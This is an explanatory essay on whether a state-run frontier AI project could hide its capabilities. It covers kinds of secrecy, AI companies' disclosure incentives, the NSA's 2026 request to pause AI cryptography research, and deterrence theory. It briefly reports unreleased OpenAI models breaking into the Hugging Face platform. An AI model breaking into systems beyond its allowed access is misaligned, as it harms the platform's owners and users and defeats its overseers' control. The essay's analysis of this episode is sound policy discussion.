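# Could a Government-Run AI Project Keep Its Capabilities Secret?

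## What a government-run AI project is and what it would keep secret

A government-run AI project is a publicly funded effort, owned or directed by a state, to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems anyone can currently make. Private companies lead the field today, and they publish test scores and launch products largely to attract customers, investors and staff. A publicly funded project would have less need for publicity. People who think a state could build frontier AI in secret usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

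Rivals gain a good deal from learning that something works, even if they don't know how. Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $100 billion trying to develop a new AI ability that it values at $400 billion. Its advisers think there is a 30 percent chance that the goal is reachable and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the government's own team would reach it. The attempt is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $400 billion, or $60 billion, which is less than it would cost, so the government decides against it. If it then learns that another country has succeeded, the 30 percent becomes 100, the attempt is worth $200 billion, and the government goes ahead. These figures are invented, but in general, news of a success removes the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible, even if nobody has stolen anything.

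### Four secrets

"Keeping it secret" can mean at least four things, and a project can lose one while holding the others.

*Existence secrecy* means that outsiders do not know the project exists. For example, an intelligence agency might train models in a leased warehouse without any foreign service knowing to look for them. *Feasibility secrecy* means that outsiders do not know the project's goal has proved achievable. They may know that a laboratory wants to build a system that can do AI research without human help, but not that it has succeeded. *Capability secrecy* means that outsiders know of the project but not how well its systems perform, for instance whether its hacking model finds a tenth of the serious flaws in a piece of software or nearly all of them. *Method secrecy* covers how the developers got the result, including the training recipe, the data, and the model's weights, which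 are the numbers a thief could copy to obtain the model itself.

Each of these affects the treasury's calculation differently. News that a project exists raises the 30 percent a little, because someone well informed evidently thought the goal was worth funding. News that it succeeded raises the figure to 100 percent. Knowing how well the system performs changes the estimate of what such a system is worth and how urgent it is to defend against one. A stolen method improves the rival team's odds and cuts its costs, often by a lot.

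In a recent case, a probable AI capability became public while the method behind it stayed secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and signals intelligence, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. The talks began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. The public now knows that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could, given enough compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems). Feasibility secrecy is therefore mostly gone, though the companies' belief that they could break encryption is weaker evidence than having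 done it. The mathematics itself has not been made public. Some of the disclosure came from the government, since it is hard to tell a whole country to replace its encryption without hinting at the reason. By VandeHei's account, the findings led the NSA to issue a public warning about encryption sooner than even the companies expected, with guidelines to come later.

### Classified, covert, and who pays

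A classified project's content is legally secret, but the government may openly admit that the project exists. If the project is covert, the government hides or denies its existence. Talk of an "AI Manhattan Project" can obscure this difference, but a covert project is much harder to keep secret. The government can build a data centre for a classified project in plain view and guard only what runs inside, while for a covert project it also needs a cover story for the building.

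The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up classified testing of new AI models. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, and officials then test it. The public can read about the scheme but not the test results.

A state project also differs from a company in how it is funded. A company depends on customers and investors, who can refuse, so it has to show them something of what it can do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at close to $47 billion in May 2026 and cited internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for the year, which someone's capital has to cover. A state project would instead depend on appropriations, a legislature's grants of public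 money for stated purposes. It would have to convince legislators and, for classified work, often only a few committees and their cleared staff. Even fewer people need convincing under a black budget, which is public spending whose purpose the government hides from the public and from most legislators.

Legislators who fund an AI project still want to know what the money bought, and they usually get to ask again at the next budget. Public funding makes secrecy easier because the project briefs a small audience instead of showing products to a large one, but the gain is smaller than the phrase "no commercial pressure" suggests.

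### Forms of state control

The form a project takes determines how much commercial pressure disappears, and "nationalization" covers a wide range of forms. The Cairo Review points out that the word can obscure the practical matters: who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access, and who makes the final decision.

The lightest form of government involvement is an ordinary contract, in which a laboratory sells the state a model or a service and carries on with its other business. The laboratory still has every reason it had to advertise. Public equity stakes change less than one might expect. The government receives dividends and perhaps gets a board seat, but the company still courts customers and raises money, and the state now shares its interest in a high valuation.

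A directed private laboratory is a bigger step. Its owners keep the company, but the government decides much of what it works on and who may use the results, and in exchange steers chips, electricity and contracts to it. Large arms manufacturers already operate somewhat like this. Such a firm may run a secret programme for the state alongside a public business, and the public business will keep producing signals (anything observable from outside that changes a rival's estimate of what the project can do). The need for customers and investors disappears only at the far end of the range, with a single nationalized laboratory or a joint venture funded almost entirely by appropriations.

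China does not seem to be at that far end yet. The Cairo Review calls China's system "state steering", in which officials shape private firms through model registration, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of compute. The leading Chinese laboratories depend on elite engineers, open research networks and paying customers, and Beijing could lose all of these if it seized the laboratories outright. If that is right, a Chinese project would face much of the same commercial pressure as an American one.

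### The proposals of 2024, and the reply

The best-known forecast of a state project is *The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person. The chapter mainly argues that Washington will step in whether or not anyone thinks it wise, because no government would leave a decisive military technology to a start-up. It also argues that a government project would be welcome because private companies could not keep Chinese spies out, a chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and competing firms would not slow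 down for safety when it mattered.

Aschenbrenner compared the Project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than to literal nationalization. He imagined a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, under heavy vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave.

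The secrecy in this plan is narrower than its desert-laboratory imagery suggests. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of weights and algorithms, that is, about keeping the method secret. In a footnote, he recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, advises against repeating that, and suggests that the project's key officials should perhaps go through Senate confirmation. He also proposes offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. No one could make that offer without acknowledging the project, and the offer would be weak if other countries doubted that the project worked. The plan therefore describes a classified project that would probably have to give up feasibility secrecy on purpose.

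In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It said Congress should give the executive branch broad multiyear authority, with funding, to contract with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also said the secretary of defense should give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. The plan follows the Manhattan Project in its speed and funding but leaves the companies in private hands. Neither action concerns secrecy, though multiyear authority might help it a little, because officials would not have to explain the project to Congress every year.

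Others have thought the comparison misleading from the start. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The main reply to Aschenbrenner was that Washington would never need one dramatic takeover. The industry already had enormous private investment and tens of thousands of workers, much of it inside some of the world's most valuable corporations, and the government could get what it wanted by tightening many smaller controls, an approach called soft nationalization.

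The Cairo Review describes a sequence of increasing government control. The government first gains visibility through model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then gains a say over certain training runs and releases, and later sets up classified development streams and directs how capacity is allocated. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis strikes, partly because a seizure would raise constitutional, compensation and intellectual-property questions that nobody could settle quickly. One possible trigger for going further is officials learning too late about a large training run or a jump in capability, so a company's secrecy could itself lead to more government control.

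### Where matters stand in late 2026

Events since have mostly followed the gradual path, but with conflict, most sharply between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms forbade using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

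The courts have split. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October. As of 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

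All of this happened in public, which matters for secrecy. A private company that disagrees with the state can sue, and the lawsuit puts the state's demands into a published opinion. A nationalized laboratory would not have standing to sue.

Politicians and an AI executive have also raised the idea of the government owning part of AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately pitching a government stake, according to Lichtenberg. In July Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that under Altman's proposal, leading AI companies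 would give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund. None of these ideas would by itself turn a company into a state project.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that by September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were instead proposing to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members of a new body under the director of national intelligence. A body run by an intelligence chief could plausibly do classified work, but Trump announced this one openly. The NSA's encryption talks ended with the administration asking the companies to pause that line of work, which amounts to state direction without ownership.

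Calls for full nationalization have grown louder over the same months. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Opponents mostly cite efficiency and liberty. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition shows an industry which ideas work, that officials would instead choose the firms and the technical approaches, and that broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the risks. Thierer also rejects equity stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft nationalization", a different use of the phrase from the staged controls above. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned of a fusion of corporate and government power. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) objects more mildly,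 arguing that the state should act as referee rather than main player.

Thierer's argument has an implication for secrecy that he does not pursue. If a government lab is slower than the private firms still working alongside it, one of those firms will reach the same result and announce it. Others will then know the result is possible, even if nobody at the government lab leaked anything.

### Public ownership without secrecy

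Several advocates of public ownership support it because they expect more openness. The clearest example is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator). They would nationalize the companies only if the companies failed financially. They would then split each company in two, running its research as a national laboratory under congressional oversight and its computing as a regulated utility, like water or power. The most important models could then become "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. Schneier and his co-author cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already operate public AI laboratories. Senator Sanders's fund would also tend toward openness, since it would give ordinary Americans voting rights and seats on company boards.

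A laboratory of the sort Schneier and Sanders describe would be funded by the same government as Aschenbrenner's Project but would keep almost none of the same secrets. Three private companies withheld the encryption results for months, even though they had shareholders to impress and no government funding. Public funding removes the commercial reasons to disclose capabilities, but whether a project keeps them secret depends on what its government wants rivals to believe and how much it can hide from people who are looking.

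## The record of AI companies: why they reveal capabilities and what public funding would change

The companies' months of silence about encryption were unusual. They normally announce what their systems can do soon after finding out, and sometimes well before anyone can buy the system. Some of their reasons for doing so come from the need for revenue and capital, which a project funded by appropriations would not have. Other reasons would still apply to researchers in a government laboratory.

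### Investors and customers

OpenAI still depends on investors. In November 2026 it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That valuation rests largely on systems the company has not yet released, so impressive results from an unreleased model are worth money to it right away.

A company that sells shares to the general public has to reveal more. In October Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that American law requires before a stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had raised $141 billion, had $131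 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted a warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing made public the company's goal, its cash and the size of its computing orders, which a foreign intelligence service would normally have to spy to learn about a rival project.

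However, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The filing gives rivals fairly solid figures on money and compute, but Anthropic wrote the rest to reassure shareholders.

Customers want to know whether a new model beats the one they already use, so companies publish test scores with each launch. The launch itself reveals more than the scores, because once anyone can pay to query the model, a rival laboratory can run its own tests and measure the model about as precisely as it likes. The rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that several federal agencies help American companies counter distillation. A model on open sale therefore continuously reveals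 its capabilities and some of the method behind them. A state project that sold nothing would avoid this, which is probably the largest gain in secrecy that public funding could bring.

Specialists can disagree about how fast AI models are improving even when the models are on sale. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line of capability growth. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs independent tests, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A rival who could not use the models at all would be much less certain about their progress than these specialists are.

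### Developers, staff and scientific credit

Many firms build products on models they rent from AI companies, and these outside developers need to know how the models will behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a Constitution, which describe the values and principles their models learn to follow. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, points out that no American law requires companies to publish such documents and proposes one that would. Outside developers are also customers, so it is hard to find a disclosure that they alone brought about. But a well-built product can show abilities in the underlying model that the AI company never advertised.

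Competition for staff also gives companies a reason to reveal capabilities, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial, since no company announces that it published a proof in order to recruit. The researchers who can do this work usually have offers from several laboratories, and most would like to join one that is ahead. A laboratory can show candidates its best results in confidence once they are interested enough to talk, but public results attract them before then. Public money can pay the salaries, but it does not change what researchers want from a job, and secrecy makes the job harder to describe.

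AI companies have made their most striking disclosures to gain scientific credit. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

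Companies publish results before the product is ready because credit goes to whoever publishes first. If OpenAI had kept the unit distance result until the model was ready for sale, another laboratory might have published it first. A proof is also an unusually good signal of capability, because anyone competent can check it without trusting the company, and it reveals almost nothing about how the company trained the model. But it sets only a lower limit on capability, and readers cannot tell from it how many attempts failed, how much compute the successful one used, or what else the model can do.

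Companies have also published results about AI that does AI research. A secretive state would probably want to hide this ability most, since it speeds up work on all the others. The Institute for Progress describes a long-running Anthropic experiment in which the company's models now clearly beat people, given a fixed amount of time, at making AI training run faster. In another Anthropic project, on an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

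A government that saw a 30 percent chance of automating AI research would raise its estimate after reading Anthropic's results, even without knowing how Anthropic got them.

### Publishing results and hiding methods

Companies used to explain their methods as well. Fist and colleagues write that in 2020 OpenAI published details of the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's capabilities to its design, its data and the compute used to train it. Fist and colleagues say that public disclosure about the science of AI development is now minimal.

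AI companies reveal their capabilities and guard their methods for commercial reasons. Customers and investors pay for performance, so a company gains by showing it. They do not need to know the methods, and a competitor who learned them could undercut the company. Private companies therefore already have strong reasons to keep their methods secret, and replacing their investors with public funding would add little. A government could provide better security and heavier penalties for leaks, but it can extend both to private companies, through its security services and criminal law, without funding the research.

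Keeping methods secret may also protect less than the companies suppose. Fist and colleagues think most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical relationships that nobody now publishes. They make an exception for some recent breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

### Companies that have held back

Of the private AI companies, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) behaves most like a state project. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and for two years it published no model and sold no product. The chipmaker Nvidia nevertheless took a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI said the money would let it multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia reportedly invested $5 billion after a rare private look inside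 the laboratory (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*). If so, a confidential demonstration can sometimes be enough to persuade investors, much as a closed briefing can satisfy a committee.

SSI's example has limits. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion in late August, about a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised by October. Nobody has yet shown that a company can raise money on Anthropic's scale through private viewings. SSI also wasn't completely silent. It announced how fast its compute would grow, and an influential investor said that its first model might arrive in August. Late that month, Globes still described the product as a mystery that SSI might soon unveil.

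Anthropic took a different course with Claude Mythos, a model with a marked jump in hacking ability. The company first gave it only to selected partners, which according to The Blaze included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic publicly warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so people knew roughly why they could not use it. OpenAI had done much the same in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than later models. Restricting access protects against misuse and distillation, but it does little to keep capabilities secret when the company also issues a warning, which is itself a claim about what the model can do. Some readers took the Mythos warning partly as advertising. If they were right, commercial pressure contributed to this disclosure too.

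A company that holds a model back has a reason to talk about it, because customers and investors expect releases and want to know why one is late. In August 2026 OpenAI told journalists that it was slowing the release of its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) connects the delay to potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had said that Astra reached a "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. So rivals learned roughly how dangerous the model was before most customers could try it.

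Anthropic went further and described a model it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, which covers "Model 2". Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself) and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than that to Mythos. Several bills in Congress would require companies to report on internal models, mostly to the government, which would give them a reason to disclose that doesn't depend on their need for money.

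The gap between internal and public models had apparently widened by November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

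This is decent evidence that companies under full commercial pressure can keep a large part of their capabilities from the public. The sources are anonymous, and some have a motive to stress the danger because they fear that executives will put profit before safety. But the mathematical proofs and the July break-ins at the AI platform Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models support the same conclusion. Outsiders know that the gap exists and have a few examples of the hidden capabilities, but they do not have a score, a price or a list of what the models still get wrong. What remains secret is mostly the size of the gap, and the companies have kept it secret without public funding.

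If the companies keep their best models in-house, they could still sell what the models produce, such as software or scientific results. Customers would then see only the finished work, and rivals could no longer test the models directly. This would make the companies more like a state project in how much they reveal.

### What appropriations would take away

The table assumes a project that is funded entirely by public money and sells nothing. The last row covers the reasons companies give for withholding a model.

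| Pressure | What companies reveal because of it | Effect of appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Finances, plans, compute orders, results from unreleased models | Remove it. Legislators ask similar questions, mostly in private |
| Customers | Test scores and the product itself | Remove it. Government users still learn what the system can do |
| Outside developers | Technical documents, behaviour specifications, products built on the model | Remove it |
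| Competition for staff | Results that show a laboratory is ahead | Leave it |
| Scientific credit | Papers and proofs | Weaken it. The institution needs less publicity, but its scientists still want recognition |
| Explaining caution | Risk reports and announced delays | Weaken it. No customer is waiting, though legislators may be |

Public funding is most effective at preventing the disclosures that let a rival measure a system precisely, because those come from selling the system. It has the least effect on researchers' desire to share their work. A scientist who has just proved a famous conjecture will want to tell colleagues regardless of who pays the salary, so a government that wants to prevent this has to rely on classification rules. Those rules can forbid publication, but they also make the laboratory less attractive to such scientists.

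### A private base with a classified last step

A government might try to keep its AI capabilities secret without funding the whole industry. Most military technology already works this way. Steel, electricity and computing come from open commercial markets, and the state keeps secret only the last stages of production, where those inputs become a particular weapon. In AI, companies would build and sell general models, and a defence agency would add its own data, tools and instructions inside a classified facility.

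The last step can matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays cited results from SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of them, while Devin, a coding agent that wraps a model in extra tools, solved between 14 and 23 percent. The figures are old, but a rival who knew only GPT-4's score would have badly underestimated what a model with tools could do. An agency with good tools and data that nobody else has might create a similar gap and keep it secret.

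But the contractors keep their investors and customers, so every pressure in the table still applies to the base model. The public version also ends feasibility secrecy for anything it can do. If rivals can see that a commercial model finds serious flaws in software, they can assume that the classified system built on it does so at least as well.

Contractors also like to announce their government work. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic early in 2026, OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The announcement did not describe what the military would do with the models, but rivals could learn from it that the classified work existed and whose models it would use. Publicly traded contractors must also inform shareholders, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among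 its business risks.

A bigger difficulty is that the dangerous ability may already be in the base. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses while testing their own unreleased models, without any classified last step. The comparison with electricity fails here because a power station cannot find a flaw in a cipher on its own. The hybrid seems well suited to hiding particular uses, such as which networks an agency attacks and how often it succeeds. It would be poor at hiding a general leap in ability unless the state also controlled what the companies could study and say about their own models.

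### The NSA's request

The United States tried something like that control in the autumn of 2026. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. A day before the report, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

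The government asked for silence as well as a halt to research. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not mention a pause, and even cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

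The companies also withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. A rival who knew the timing could guess which generation of model had found the weaknesses, and so how capable its own model would need to be to do the same.

Anthropic had behaved differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could take the scientific credit at little risk. The company gave up most of the credit for the later findings, which concerned cryptography that people rely on every day.

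The secret also held while Anthropic was selling shares to the public, when pressure from investors is near its strongest. But investors reward news of a better product rather than news of a flaw in the world's encryption. When the NSA and the technology companies announced on 2 December that important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

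That announcement made the findings public, and Google and the software group Mozilla then brought forward their moves to stronger encryption. The press revealed the pause. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused such work, and three days later The New York Times attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. By then, Anthropic's pause had stayed out of the news for one or two months.

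VandeHei's reporting suggests that the government's influence goes well beyond cryptography. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If his reporting is accurate, companies have already left some capabilities unannounced because officials objected, and outsiders can't tell how many.

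The NSA is considering permanent rules, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said these are decisions for the government to make. Reuters could not establish how the rules would work or who would enforce them. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and American attempts to control advanced encryption in the 1990s failed. Clearances would also bind only the people required to hold them, so a mathematician abroad who found the same weaknesses could still publish them.

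## The theory: why governments reveal or conceal what they can do

Governments often want rivals to know what they can do, although the NSA asked for silence about encryption. In 2015 China paraded two missiles that it had never shown in public: the DF-21D, designed to hit ships, and the DF-26, which can reach the American base on Guam. It paraded more new weapons in 2019. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) contrasts these displays with an earlier period in which China hid its new weapons so that other countries would not unite against it. China held these parades even though its army had no customers or investors to impress and its leaders faced no competitive election. A government running an AI project would likewise have reasons to disclose what the project could do, even without commercial pressure.

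### Reasons to show a capability

A weapon deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. Mahnken quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program." The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system for launching its nuclear missiles even after an American strike had killed the leadership, but kept it secret for some time, during which it did nothing to discourage a strike. The US Air Force, by contrast, declassified a group of satellites that watch other satellites in high orbit, partly so that anyone planning to interfere with American satellites would know that the Air Force could see them. A government whose AI could quickly trace a cyberattack to its source would have the same reason to say so.

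Secrecy can also make a rival overconfident, because a country that does not know about its opponent's weapons may think it could win a war. AI makes this mistake easier because it cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and the available measurements are imprecise (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two governments could go to war because each believed it had the better systems.

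Allies and neutral countries also watch what a government reveals. Holmes (2020), of the US Naval War College, argued in *Article Review 145* that countries in a long rivalry compete for opinion at home and abroad, and that people tend to side with whoever looks likely to win. A weapon's appearance can affect that judgment more than its quality. During the Cold War, Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles and guns were in plain view, while American ships seemed unimpressive because they kept their far better weapons inside the hull. An AI system's capabilities aren't visible in this way, so a government that wanted prestige from one would have to publish something the system had done, such as a proof or a medical discovery.

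Leaders also use secret weapons to impress voters. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons in a televised speech with digital animations. In his first term, Donald Trump several times mentioned a "super duper missile" that his government had not disclosed. More recently, he has insisted that the United States leads China and everyone else in AI. If the best evidence for that were classified, a president whose claim was under attack would be tempted to mention it.

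Officials who run a secret programme have to keep it funded. Secrecy raises the programme's costs, through security checks and separate computer networks, and reduces the number of people who can argue for the money. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified war games in which many players learned only that certain secret weapons existed and would work. One participant called the weapons "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a system can't build plans around it, and they are unlikely to give up part of their own budget for it.

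Secrecy also makes it hard for soldiers to practise with a new weapon. In the 1860s the French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly that it had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war with Prussia. An AI project that wanted military units to use its models well would have to brief many more people.

Democratic accountability is another reason to disclose capabilities, though a government can provide some of it without informing the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. They would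 also have a protected way to object. None of this requires publication, but it would create a detailed, constantly updated record of what the systems can do, and more people would read it.

Ordinary voters would still know nothing, and governments have sometimes decided that voters should know something even about their most secret weapons. The United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it built the atomic bomb, days after first using one.

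### When revealing is worth it

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have tried to work out when these gains justify giving up a secret. They study clandestine capabilities, meaning those that may stop working once an opponent knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a way of disabling enemy missiles through their software may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even some of the ability.

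A government could announce such a capability and withhold the proof, but rivals would probably not believe it. Green and Long compare this to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general hears that the Soviets have a machine that will destroy all life on Earth after any nuclear attack, and dismisses the claim as a trick. A demonstration would convince rivals, but it might also show them what to fix.

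Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, think this conclusion is too strong for long peacetime rivalries, where political gains can build up over years. They expect a state to reveal a capability if it has, or could build, another way to do the same job, and if the adversary would struggle to respond.

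Their 2017 essay gives an example of each choice. CANOPY WING, known from East German intelligence sources, was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s meant to disrupt Soviet command systems. The United States kept it secret because it offered a rare advantage and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release carried less risk because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

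The main test of the theory is the long case study in *Conceal or Reveal?* of American antisubmarine warfare during the Cold War. The case fits the predictions, but it is only one case, and the people who proposed the theory chose it. Holmes wanted them to say what the theory implies for submarines today, and applying it to AI goes even further beyond the evidence.

Mahnken asks similar questions but is more willing to use disclosure as a weapon. He would have a government consider five things:

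- how much the rival thinks the capability matters
- how the rival's bureaucracy will react
- how fast the rival can counter it
- how much effort that will take
- how soon the revealing state can make its own next move.

By these criteria, revealing a capability looks best when the rival will care a great deal but respond slowly and at great expense, and when the revealing state has the capability's successor nearly ready. Mahnken sometimes counts the rival's response as a benefit. If China spends more on defending its interior, for example, it has less to spend on its periphery. He also suggests hinting at breakthroughs that haven't happened and showing off abandoned projects, so that rivals waste money on countering them.

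Bluffs of this kind would make honest announcements less informative. A government that heard a rival claim to have automated AI research would have to consider that the claim might be false. Its estimate of the chance that this was possible might rise from 30 percent to 60 percent rather than to 100, so some feasibility secrecy would remain.

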